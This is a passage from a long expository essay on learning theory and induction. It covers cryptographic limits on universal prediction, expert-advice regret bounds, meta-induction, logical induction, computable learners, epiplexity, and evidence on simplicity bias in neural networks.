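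Goldberg and colleagues also use this argument against much weaker tasks. They compare five, which range from predicting sequences to guessing labels slightly better than chance when efficient random processes choose both the inputs and the rule. An efficient method for any of the five would yield one for every weaker task. If one-way functions exist, even the weakest task has no efficient method, so none of the five does. These results apply to methods that must work for every rule a small circuit can compute. Practical machine learning can still succeed because its methods come with no such general guarantee and do not break standard cryptography.

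*Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves a similar limit for quantum computers that predict quantum data, assuming that one-way puzzles (a quantum analogue of one-way functions) exist.

### If one-way functions do not exist

In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested the converse, that efficient universal prediction is possible if there are no one-way functions. They treated prediction as inverting a function. The function that turns a random program into the first part of its output after t steps is easy to compute, so if no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can work back from most outputs to a program that prints them. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had shown that such an algorithm can also be made to choose nearly at random among all the programs that fit. Running the chosen program a little further gives a forecast, and these forecasts have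 nearly the same probabilities as those of a time-limited version of M.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation as possible if, for every efficient random process, an efficient algorithm can take an output and sample coin tosses that could have produced it, with nearly the right probabilities. This is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

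Impagliazzo and Levin did not publish a proof for prediction. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied one. (Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a world that has hard problems but no one-way functions. They suggest that "Learnabilica" would be a better name.) Together with a result of Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, their proof shows that three statements are equivalent:

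- There are no one-way functions, not even ones that are hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths.
- An efficient algorithm can find the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of most random strings, where only programs that finish within a given time count.
- An efficient learner can predict most sequences that arise in two steps: a fixed short program writes the source, and the source writes the data.

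The third statement concerns averages, so the learner may fail on particular sources, but it does not need to know the program that writes them. Hirahara and Nanashima show that the learner's running time grows exponentially with the source's computational depth. Roughly, a string has depth d for a time limit t if, among random programs that print it, a fraction 2⁻ᵈ do so within t steps. For example, about a thousandth of the programs that print a string of depth 10 do so in time. Efficient random processes rarely produce deep strings, because the probability of a depth above d is at most about t × 2⁻ᵈ. But many deep strings exist, and the learner can fail on a source that contains one.

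Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, obtained a learner that handles every source, but they needed the stronger assumption that an efficient randomised algorithm can estimate the complexity of every string, not just of most. Given a string of n bits and a time limit, the algorithm must return a value between the string's Kolmogorov complexity and its time-bounded complexity plus a term of order log n. The assumption would hold if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were easy to solve on average. It would also rule out one-way functions, so most cryptographers presumably think it is false.

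The main idea is to divide the history into blocks so that the learner never has to invert all of it at once. The learner gives the completed blocks to the candidate programs as extra input, much like the oracle tape of Ebtekar and colleagues, and the programs have to reproduce only the current, unfinished block. If that block has ten bits, the learner can run random programs until one of them prints those bits, which takes on the order of a thousand attempts.

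The number of observations this requires can be close to the minimum. For a source of 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both 0.1, any learner needs on the order of 100,000 rounds, however much time it has. One of the two algorithms needs on the order of a million, but its running time is t raised to a power that grows like 1/δ. The other is efficient in all the parameters, but its bound is on the order of 100 trillion rounds even when each block is a single bit. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

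Drawing random programs for short blocks is efficient without any assumption, so Hirahara and Nanashima obtain a result that holds whether or not one-way functions exist. They construct a fixed list of efficient predictors with increasing running times. If any efficient predictor can forecast the next bit of a source to within every constant error, then so can predictors on this list. They also show that such prediction is possible exactly when the source is compressible block by block, meaning that short, fast programs can encode each block given the earlier ones, at a total length close to the source's entropy.

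This guarantee is a form of optimality against all efficient rivals, and every predictor on the list can run on a computer. On a source with a hidden key, no efficient rival succeeds either, so the guarantee is empty. The theorem also doesn't specify how much time a given source requires, and it covers only constant errors in predicting single bits. Hirahara and Nanashima add that simulating a universal machine introduces a large hidden constant, which may make the algorithm too slow for practical use.

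The hardness comes from calculating probabilities under a time-bounded universal distribution. Drawing a sample only requires running a random program for t steps. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that calculating the probability of a given string, however, is efficient roughly when there are no one-way functions. Its learning method therefore uses only approximate samples.

### A finite pool of experts

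All these difficulties come from comparing the learner with an enormous class of programs. If the learner is compared with only a hundred predictors and can see all their forecasts, a simple algorithm guarantees that it does nearly as well as the best of them on any data. The field of prediction with expert advice studies such algorithms, and Sterkenburg notes that it also provides the approach behind the regret bound for mixtures.

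Under log loss, an equal mixture of 100 experts never falls more than log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, behind the best. Many practical losses have a fixed maximum instead, such as a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1. The learner gives an expert with total loss L so far a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where the number η controls how quickly it abandons unsuccessful experts. It then follows an expert drawn at random according to these weights. With N experts and T rounds, the bound takes three steps:

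1. If every expert starts with weight 1, the final total weight is at least e^(−ηL), where L is now the best expert's total loss.
2. In each round, the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least η times the learner's expected loss, minus η²/8. This follows from a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1.
3. Adding up the rounds and comparing with step 1, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

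Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimises this bound, so the regret is at most √(T ln N / 2). For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06 and the regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 per round. Over a million rounds, the regret is at most about 1,520, or 0.0015 per round.

In the worst case, the total regret has to grow at this rate. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin tosses and each of the 100 experts guesses at random. After 10,000 rounds, the typical spread in their scores is 50, and the luckiest expert should make about 125 fewer mistakes than average. No learner can expect to identify that expert in advance.

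The learner must also be allowed to randomise. Over 10,000 rounds of guessing 0 or 1, at least one of the two constant guesses is right at least half the time, but a learner that combines them deterministically can still be wrong in every round. A learner that chooses between them at random can keep its expected number of mistakes within 59 of the better rule's total, provided that whoever chooses each outcome does not first see that round's draw.

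The computation needed per round is proportional to the number of experts. If the pool contained all programs of up to 1,000 bits, the regret bound for 10,000 rounds would rise only to about 1,860, an average of 0.19 per round, but the learner would have to consult up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs in each round.

### From expert advice to a justification of induction

Gerhard Schurz's *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) uses these bounds to justify induction. Schurz distinguishes object-induction, which predicts events from past events, from meta-induction, which predicts by weighting the available methods according to their past success.

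1. In every possible world, meta-induction does at least as well in the long run as any method available to the forecaster. This is a theorem, so it does not assume that the future will resemble the past.
2. It is therefore reasonable to use meta-induction.
3. So far, object-induction has been more successful than its rivals, such as clairvoyance.
4. Meta-induction therefore recommends using object-induction now.

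The appeal to past success in step 3 looks circular, since Hume questioned this very reasoning. Schurz replies that the theorem in step 1 already justifies relying on past success at the meta-level, without appeal to experience. Schurz's argument resembles Reichenbach's, but its claim of optimality has a proof, and it covers rivals of any kind, including fortune-tellers.

Sterkenburg (2020), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, concludes that the meta-inductive argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction, with two qualifications. First, the argument must assume that a scientific way of predicting exists and has been significantly more successful than the alternatives. Second, it justifies keeping to this method for now but doesn't show that the method will go on succeeding. If fortune-tellers started to predict better than scientists, meta-induction would eventually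 favour their predictions.

Sterkenburg also points out in a companion paper that the theorem covers a fixed, finite pool of methods, whereas people keep inventing new ones. A meta-inductivist who has done as well as every existing method has no guarantee of doing as well as one proposed tomorrow. Sterkenburg therefore argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality for growing pools.

Under log loss, a learner can prepare for methods that do not exist yet by reserving some weight for them and treating each as agreeing with the mixture until it appears. From then on, the learner's regret relative to the new method is at most minus the logarithm of the weight reserved for it. If the ith method receives a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), the regret relative to the thousandth is at most about 20 bits. This protects the learner against methods that someone eventually proposes, but the bound is weaker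 for each later method. It does not cover methods that nobody thinks of, which seems acceptable because a forecaster can't be blamed for not using them.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Limited computation also creates uncertainty about questions that have a definite answer. The trillionth digit of π is fixed, but someone who has not calculated it can reasonably give each possible value a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires every logical truth to have probability 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for a reasoner that discovers logical facts over time.

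"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, and a separate process publishes more proven theorems. A trader is an efficient algorithm that decides each day what to buy and sell, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. At each stage, the possible values of a trader's shares are those consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market.

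Suppose an efficient program lists infinitely many theorems whose proofs are very long, and their prices keep falling below 90 cents. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit, and repeat. It would never risk more than 90 cents, and its profits would grow without limit. The market must therefore learn to price these theorems close to $1 when they are listed, possibly long before anyone proves them.

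Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can meet the criterion. Their algorithm adds traders every day from a list of all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one large trader. Because the orders vary continuously with prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the combined trader cannot profit from that day's orders. For example, if it would buy a share at every price below $1, the price is set to $1, where buying cannot make a profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the combined trader's total profit stays bounded over all days. If any one trader could exploit the market, so could the combined trader, which would contradict this bound.

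The diagonal argument still applies to these prices. Some sentences are true exactly when their own price, on the day they are listed, is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the listing-day prices of successive sentences of this kind converge to 50 cents. The market therefore does no better than guessing on them, like any computable predictor on its diagonal sequence, but no trader with continuous orders can make unlimited profits from this.

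Another theorem connects the criterion to Solomonoff induction. If the sentences describe successive bits about which nothing is provable, the limiting prices dominate M. This is consistent with M being uncomputable because the limit of the computable daily prices is itself uncomputable.

The criterion is similar to identification in the limit, because it allows any finite amount of bad pricing. A trader may profit by a million dollars before the prices are corrected, and the theorems contain no useful bound on how long this takes. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Logical induction shows that a computer can in principle reason well about unproven claims, but it doesn't help in choosing between two reasoners that have a year to work.

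### Learning by a program that must halt

The probably approximately correct (PAC) criterion has explicit sample sizes, but in its usual form without a time limit, a learner can be any function from samples to classifiers, even one that no program can compute. In *On Learnability with Computable Learners*, Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020) also required the learner to be a program that always halts and returns a computable classifier. Under this requirement, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that a class is learnable if the learner has to choose its classifier from the class.

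A simple class of classifiers illustrates the problem. The cases to be classified are computer programs and pairs of a program and a number of steps. For each program i that halts, the class contains one classifier, which labels as positive only i itself and the pair of i with the number of steps i runs before halting. This class has a VC dimension of 1, and a computer can check whether a proposed classifier belongs to it by running the program for the stated number of steps.

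Suppose every example is case i with the label "yes". If program i halts, one classifier in the class makes no mistakes. If it does not, every classifier in the class is always wrong. Given enough copies of this example, a learner that must return a nearly best classifier returns the classifier for i exactly when program i halts. No program can do this for every i, because that would solve the halting problem.

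Here the learner can avoid the difficulty by returning a classifier from outside the class, which labels case i positive and everything else negative. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) shows that this does not always work. Some classes with a finite VC dimension and checkable membership have no computable learner, even among learners allowed to return any computable classifier. The paper also considers learners that must be able to calculate how many examples they need. A class has such a learner that chooses only from the class exactly when its VC dimension is finite and a program can find the classifier in it with the fewest errors on any sample.

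Learning without a fixed distribution has a similar gap. *Computable Universal Online Learning* studies a game in which an adversary picks the cases and the learner must make only finitely many mistakes. It shows that for some classes, even ones that are fairly simple in terms of computability, the learner has a winning strategy but no computable one.

These results show that the fundamental theorem linking learnability to VC dimension depends on allowing uncomputable learners. The classes that separate the two notions are artificial, though, because they encode the halting problem. Limits on running time matter more in practice. A class of pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys is finite, so it has a computable learner that needs few examples, but no known learner for it is fast enough to use.

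### What a bounded observer can learn from data

A limit on computation also changes how much there is to learn from data. Suppose a short program expands a 128-bit seed into a million pseudorandom bits. Their Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few hundred bits, since the program and its seed describe them completely. But to an observer who cannot find the seed, they look like a million coin tosses. Such an observer can learn almost nothing from them, and neither their Kolmogorov complexity nor their apparent randomness measures that amount.

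In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the minimum description length principle, with expected log loss, to choose among probability models that can run within a fixed time limit. The length of the chosen model, which they call the epiplexity of the data, measures the structure that an observer with limited time can use. The model's expected log loss, which they call time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

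No efficient model predicts the million pseudorandom bits noticeably better than a fair coin. The chosen model is therefore very short, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is close to a million. A million zeros also have low epiplexity, but almost no entropy. An encyclopedia should have high epiplexity, because a model that encodes its vocabulary, grammar and facts is long but reduces the log loss by more than its own length.

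Finzi and colleagues prove the result for pseudorandom data, but they prove much less about the existence of high epiplexity. They show that, if one-way functions exist, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, that is on the order of 20. The evidence that real data contain far more comes from experiments.

Researchers cannot find the best model exactly, so they estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. One method adds up how far the network's loss on each new piece of data exceeds its loss at the end of training. If the excess averages 0.2 bits per symbol over a billion symbols, for example, the estimate is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The idea is that a network whose loss keeps falling is still learning structure. If its loss falls at once to a fixed level, or never falls, there is little structure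 it can learn.

In one experiment, networks learned to predict the results of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly change according to a simple local rule. All the rules have equally short programs, but the networks learned very different amounts from them. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, and its data had low entropy and low epiplexity. Rule 30 is chaotic, and its data had high entropy but almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces patterns that interact in complicated ways, and a network could learn a lot from them. An observer with unlimited time would only need to know the rule and the starting row. Someone with less time benefits from knowing regularities in the rule's consequences, and so may need a model longer than the program that produced the data.

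The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games, with either the moves first and the final position second, or the reverse. Working out the final position from the moves requires only the rules of chess, but working out the moves from the position is harder. This harder order led to a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, and the networks trained on it were later better at judging which side was winning. By the usual definition, a game contains the same information in either order. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way permutations exist, order must make such a difference for some data, because these functions are much harder to invert than to compute.

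They also found more epiplexity in text than in images, although much more of the information in the images looked random. They suggest this helps explain why training on text prepares a network for so many other tasks. This is plausible, but the estimates depend on the networks, the training method and the amount of computation, so they measure what one kind of learner absorbed. Epiplexity also counts all structure equally, even though a network that has absorbed a lot from chess games may be no better at reading medical scans.

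## The match between inductive bias and the world

The structure a network has absorbed helps with a new kind of problem if the network's bias matches that problem well enough. The guarantees so far leave us to judge this match informally, but we can measure it in bits if the learner's problems come from a probability distribution.

### Measuring the match in bits

Let D(f) be the probability that f is the target, meaning the function that the learner has to find, and let w(f) be the learner's prior weight for f. By the regret bound for mixtures, the learner loses at most −log₂ w(f) bits more than someone who knows the target from the start. (If the target fixes every label and the data eventually rule out every other function, the learner's total loss is exactly this amount.) For each f, log₂ 1/w(f) equals log₂ 1/D(f) plus log₂ D(f)/w(f), so averaging over the problems gives

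average of −log₂ w(target) = sum of D(f) log₂ 1/D(f) + sum of D(f) log₂ (D(f)/w(f)).

The first sum is the entropy of D, which is large when the problems are varied and hard to guess. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of w from D. It is zero if w equals D and positive otherwise, so it measures the penalty for a mismatch.

Suppose there are 2²⁰ functions, about a million, but only 1,024 of them ever occur as targets, all equally often. The entropy is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. A learner with a prior weight of 1/1,024 on each of these targets needs 10 bits to describe each one. A learner with equal weights on all 2²⁰ functions needs 20 bits, because its weight for each target is 1,024 times too small, which adds a divergence of 10 bits to the entropy. By the bound for short programs that fit the data, the first learner needs about 100 examples for 10% error and 95% confidence, and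 the second needs about 170.

A prior can match the world perfectly and still be useless for learning. If every function from 20 yes-or-no features to a yes-or-no answer is equally probable, the uniform prior has zero divergence from the world, but the entropy is 1,048,576 bits, one for each possible case. No-free-lunch theorems average over functions in this way, and in such a world the learner can only look up each answer. Successful learning therefore requires both a world with low entropy and a prior with low divergence from it.

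### Assumptions that change the learning rate

Learners often assume that nearby inputs have similar outputs, and the exact form of this assumption can matter more than the amount of data. Suppose a learner observes a function's exact value at n points of its choice between 0 and 1. If the output never changes by more than the input does, the learner can divide the interval into n equal parts, observe the value at the middle of each, and predict that value for the whole part. Its error is then at most 1/(2n). No method can guarantee a smaller error, because some point always lies at least 1/(2n) from every observation. If all the observed values are 0, the function's value at that point could be either 1/(2n) or -1/(2n).

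Now suppose that the slope also never changes by more than the input does. Straight lines between neighbouring observations then have an error of at most h²/8, where h is the distance between observations. With n observations, the error falls like 1/n² instead of 1/n. For an error of 0.0001, the learner needs 37 observations instead of 5,000. If the assumption is false and the function has a sharp corner between two of those 37 points, the error can reach 0.014, more than a hundred times larger. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a stricter assumption of this kind from statistics, which limits how fast the third derivative of a probability density can change.

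Smoothness is a weak assumption when there are many inputs. Suppose a function takes ten numbers between 0 and 1, and its output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the learner has to divide the space into cubes with sides of 0.1 and observe the centre of each, which takes 10 billion observations. With any fewer, some cube contains no observation, and the learner's estimate at that cube's centre may be 0.05 too high or too low. Halving the error takes 1,024 times as many observations.

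Suppose the learner also knows that the function is a sum of ten functions of one input each. It can then vary one input at a time through ten values while holding the other nine fixed, which takes 91 observations. These determine the function's value at all 10 billion centres, because the effects of the inputs add up. Halving the error now takes 191 observations.

Many useful functions have a deeper compositional structure, in which simple operations work on the results of other simple operations. Suppose a function of 20 yes-or-no features combines them in pairs, then combines the results, and so on, like a knockout tournament. It uses 19 two-input operations, each of which is one of 16 kinds. If the learner knows the order of the pairings, there are at most 16¹⁹ = 2⁷⁶ candidates, so a uniform prior over them costs 76 bits instead of 1,048,576. There are fewer than 2⁷³ possible orders,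 so a learner that doesn't know the order pays at most 73 bits more. About 1,060 examples are then enough for 10% error and 95% confidence, compared with 7.3 million for an arbitrary function. (This leaves out the time it takes to find a function that fits.)

### Evidence that real data are compressible

These savings depend on whether real problems have the assumed structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real data and neural networks share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Any compressed version of the data gives an upper limit on the data's complexity.

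A trained classifier can compress labels. If the sender and receiver both have the inputs and the classifier, a label to which the classifier gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to send. The total must also include the lengths of the classifier and the decoding program. Without compression, 50,000 labels with ten equally common values take about 166,000 bits. The probability that uniformly random labels can be shortened by even 100 bits is below one in 10²⁹. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large compression of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of photographs, and in most of their tabular data sets.

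Goldblum and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem in these terms. If labels are uniformly random, then with high probability no classifier of K bits can save much more than K bits in total when used to encode them. A classifier of 10,000 bits can therefore save only about 1% of the bits needed to encode a million random yes-or-no labels. The compression results show that real labels are far from uniformly random. Few people believed they were uniform, however, and the results leave open an enormous range of non-uniform distributions, each with its own matching prior.

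### Evidence that networks prefer simple functions

Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables, such as records of airline delays, into images in which each column became a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed for photographs and assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which is false for these images. The networks still predicted well, and an error bound based on their compressed size was close to their actual test error. This suggests that the networks' general preference for compressible functions made up for the wrong assumption about neighbouring pixels.

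Goldblum and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences generated by expressions in a small arithmetic language. The expression (2 + i) × i, for instance, generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for an expression that generates it. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

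GPT-3's preference for simple sequences might have come from its training on human text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also generated ten-bit sequences with randomly initialised GPT-2 models. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, which is 1 for all zeros and 2 for alternating bits. Simple sequences were again exponentially more common. But this measure captures only repetition, and a network that tends to produce repetitive sequences does not necessarily favour other sequences that short programs can generate.

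Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested more directly whether the bias causes the success by varying the strength of the bias. They studied functions that map seven bits to one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so it can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. They measured a function's complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv file compression, which exploits patterns that recur in the string. To estimate a network's prior over functions, they chose its parameters at random 100 million times and counted how often each function came up.

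The spread of the random parameters controls the bias. With a spread of 1, a function of complexity K had a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ, so the network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. In the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues write that the bias exactly counteracts this growth, though the curve in the earlier version is only nearly flat.

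Suppose a prior divides its weight equally among 128 levels of complexity, and level K contains 2ᴷ functions. Each function's weight then falls as 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels the growth in the number of functions. A target at level 20 has a weight of 2⁻²⁷, so it takes 27 bits to specify. Under a uniform prior it would take 128 bits, one for each input. If a function's weight fell only as 2^(−K/2), the functions at level 100 would together have 2⁴⁰ times the weight of those at level 20, and the learner would almost always pick a complex function that happened to fit the data.

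With a spread of 8, the bias was weaker, but the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The experimenters trained both kinds of network on 64 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a sample, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker one. On very complex targets, they all did badly. So a mild preference for simplicity is not enough to generalise well, and even a strong one helps only if the target is simple.

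Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying the prior for each level of complexity by the probability that the best functions at that level fit the training data. The predictions closely matched the training results, which suggests that the prior matters more here than the details of the training algorithm. On photographs and handwritten digits, a larger spread again led to worse predictions, but these problems were too large for them to calculate the corresponding probabilities. They also could not make the bias much stronger than in ordinary networks, so the experiments do not show whether a stronger bias would help.

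### Preferring some functions without excluding the rest

The usual advice in learning theory is to restrict the class of functions when data are scarce. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a learner should instead consider a very large class and prefer some of its members. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias. To see the advantage, suppose that in the earlier example with 2²⁰ functions, the learner suspects, but isn't sure, that the target is one of a particular 1,024.

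| Prior | Cost if the target is one of the 1,024 | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on the 1,024 | 10 bits | Infinite |
| Equal weight on all 2²⁰ | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Half the weight on each of these two priors | Just under 11 bits | 21 bits |

A learner that divides the weight equally between the two priors loses at most one bit more than it would with the better one, and it never rules out the truth. If the suspicion is right nine times out of ten, the average loss is about 12 bits, compared with 20 for the uniform prior.

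Wilson's main example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. If a straight line fits the data, the learner uses a straight line, because the penalty for any higher term outweighs the improvement in fit. If the data have bends, the learner can use higher terms. In simulations with three kinds of data, a polynomial of degree 15 with this penalty did as well as or better than both an ordinary polynomial of degree 15 and one of degree 2, whatever the number of examples. Goldblum and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs. They combined a small network, which does better on small data sets, with a large one, which does better on large data sets, and penalised use of the large one. The combination did well on both small and large data sets.

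Symmetries are another example. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so a designer can build a network whose predictions cannot change with rotation either. Wilson reports that networks with only a bias towards this invariance often performed as well, and performed much better when the data had the symmetry only approximately or not at all.

To explain why a large class need not overfit, Wilson uses a relative of the earlier bound for short programs that fit the data. It also covers classifiers that make errors on the sample, and it depends on the prior weight P(h) of the chosen classifier h. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

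true risk ≤ empirical error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / (2n)).

If the prior P gives shorter descriptions more weight, ln 1/P(h) is roughly ln 2 times the compressed classifier's length in bits. Suppose a classifier compresses to 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, and makes few errors on a million examples. Its true risk is then at most about 17 percentage points above its empirical error, even if the original network had a billion parameters. If the classifier compresses only to one megabyte, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

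Wilson concludes that the success of large networks never required a new theory of generalisation. The bound explains how a very large class can be harmless but, like the earlier one, gives no reason to prefer short descriptions in particular.

### Fitting noise without harm

Large networks can predict well after fitting every training example exactly, including the errors, which is called benign interpolation. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with correct labels, and then on the same photographs with random ones. The networks fitted both sets of labels almost perfectly. They did well on new photographs after training on the correct labels and, necessarily, badly after training on the random ones. A class of functions that can fit random labels is far too large for the classical bounds,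 so these bounds cannot explain the networks' success with correct labels. This success also persisted when the experimenters switched off the usual penalties for complexity.

Interpolation can be harmless. Suppose a straight line separates good mangoes from bad, but 10 of the 50 mangoes the buyer tasted have the wrong label. A classifier could follow the line everywhere except within 0.001 of those ten, where it gives the label in the sample. It fits the sample perfectly, and the exceptions cover only about 0.003% of the square. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a similar result for some linear models, in which the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise. If the exceptions were wide, the classifier would fit the sample equally well but might predict badly.

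Double descent is a related puzzle. As a class of functions grows, the error on new cases first falls and then rises, as classical theory suggests, until the class is just large enough to fit the sample perfectly. If the class grows further, the error often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A common explanation is that a larger class contains smoother functions that fit the sample, and that training tends to find them.

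The bound that Wilson uses helps little when the labels are noisy. Suppose a classifier fits n yes-or-no labels exactly, 20% of which are wrong at random. Anyone with the inputs and the classifier can recover all the labels, so the classifier must contain at least about 0.72 bits per label to record which ones are wrong. Putting 0.72n bits into the bound gives a maximum error rate of √(0.72 × ln 2 / 2), or about 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, however many examples there are. The bound can therefore guarantee good generalisation for a compressible network that fits clean labels, but not for a classifier that has memorised this much noise.

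### A theorem about classes and a hope about single functions

Many accounts of benign interpolation, Wilson's among them, appeal to simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues reconstruct their common argument as follows:

1. Many functions fit the training data perfectly, and the training algorithm favours some of them. In linear models with more features than examples, for instance, it finds the one with the smallest parameters.
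2. The favoured functions are simple, because they are smooth, have small parameters or have short descriptions.
3. Simple functions predict better, so the algorithm generalises well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem supports step 3. The classical theorems concern the size of a class, regardless of how complex its functions are. A class of ten extremely complicated functions is small, so their empirical errors are reliable guides to their true risks. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) look simple, with one adjustable parameter α, but they form a class with infinite VC dimension. The classical preference for small classes and the new preference for simple functions go by the same name, and the objection is that this shared name is being used in place of a proof.

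Which functions count as simple also depends on how one describes them, even when simplicity is measured by the size of the parameters. With the same preference for small parameters, changing the units of a feature can change the prediction. Suppose a linear model has to give 5 for the input (1, 2). The smallest parameters that do this are 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second, so the model gives 1 for the new input (1, 0). If someone measures the second feature in units twice as large, the training input becomes (1, 1). The smallest parameters are then both 2.5, and the model gives 2.5 for (1, 0).

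Wilson's bound looks like a counterexample to the objection because it applies to a single classifier and is tighter when that classifier is more compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. That seems right, but after training, anyone can check whether a particular network fits the data and compresses, and if it does, the bound holds without further assumptions about the target. The bound can't explain why training on real data so often produces such networks, because that explanation has to mention the data.

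### Where the simplicity might come from

One way to fill the gap is to assume that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen's proposal that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that this principle has no ultimate justification, but argues that we need some fundamental principle to explain why induction works, and that this is a good candidate. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the assumption too strong to accept so generally. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence for it, but that anyone who uses the assumption to explain this success cannot also use the success as evidence for the assumption.

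Another possibility is that people make data simple when they collect it, by choosing what to record, sorting it into categories and putting it in a standard form. A photograph database, for example, contains objects that people found worth naming, usually in the middle of the frame. A match between learner and data would then be less mysterious, since the people who define the problems also build the learners. This explanation works less well for internet text, which developers collect with little selection. If it is right, learners may also do worse on uncurated data.

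The last suggestion is to look for the structure of each domain instead of one explanation for everything. Robert Batterman and James Woodward have argued that natural images have particular statistical regularities, such as correlations that follow power laws, and that deep networks are good at exploiting these. Damien Teney and colleagues have found that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is nearly optimal for classifying images but not for tabular data. This is consistent with the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, in which image networks did well on tables, because a bias can be much better than chance and still far from the best. In the measure from the start of this section, its divergence can be much smaller than the uniform prior's and still amount to many avoidable bits.

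This local approach seems the most promising of the three, because people can test its claims one domain at a time. But adopting it means giving up on a general principle that simple functions predict better.

### What past problems reveal about the next

Biases towards smooth or short functions have worked on many problems, so a learner could adopt whichever bias has worked best. Within a single problem, choosing this way takes relatively few examples if they are independent draws from one distribution. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could choose among 100 million models by their errors on 20,000 extra examples, and with 99% probability the chosen model's true risk would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples.

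Ebtekar and colleagues prove that experience alone cannot justify carrying a bias over from past problems to new ones. Suppose there are N problems, and solving each one reveals a complete function from n inputs to k values. There are kⁿ such functions. After m problems, k^((N−m)n) sequences of functions fit everything the learner has seen. Any given function comes next in k^((N−m−1)n) of them, so all functions are equally common as the next target.

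The proof numbers every function, so a sequence of problems becomes a single function that maps each problem's position to the number of its target. The basic no-free-lunch count then applies to that function. In the example with 19 inputs and 19 values, suppose the target was the identity in each of a thousand problems. Among all possible continuations of the sequence, each of the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ functions comes next equally often. This is a count, not a probability. It shows that the record of past success doesn't favour any bias unless the learner already assumes some connection between past and future problems.

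Such an assumption can greatly reduce a learner's loss. Suppose the problems are independent draws from the distribution over 1,024 targets, and a 300-bit program predicts with the matching prior. A universal mixture over whole sequences of problems incurs the program's 300 bits only once, so over 100 problems it loses at most about 1,300 bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine. A learner that starts each problem with a uniform prior over all 2²⁰ functions loses 2,000 bits. But if the 101st problem comes from a different distribution, the mixture may be confidently wrong about it.

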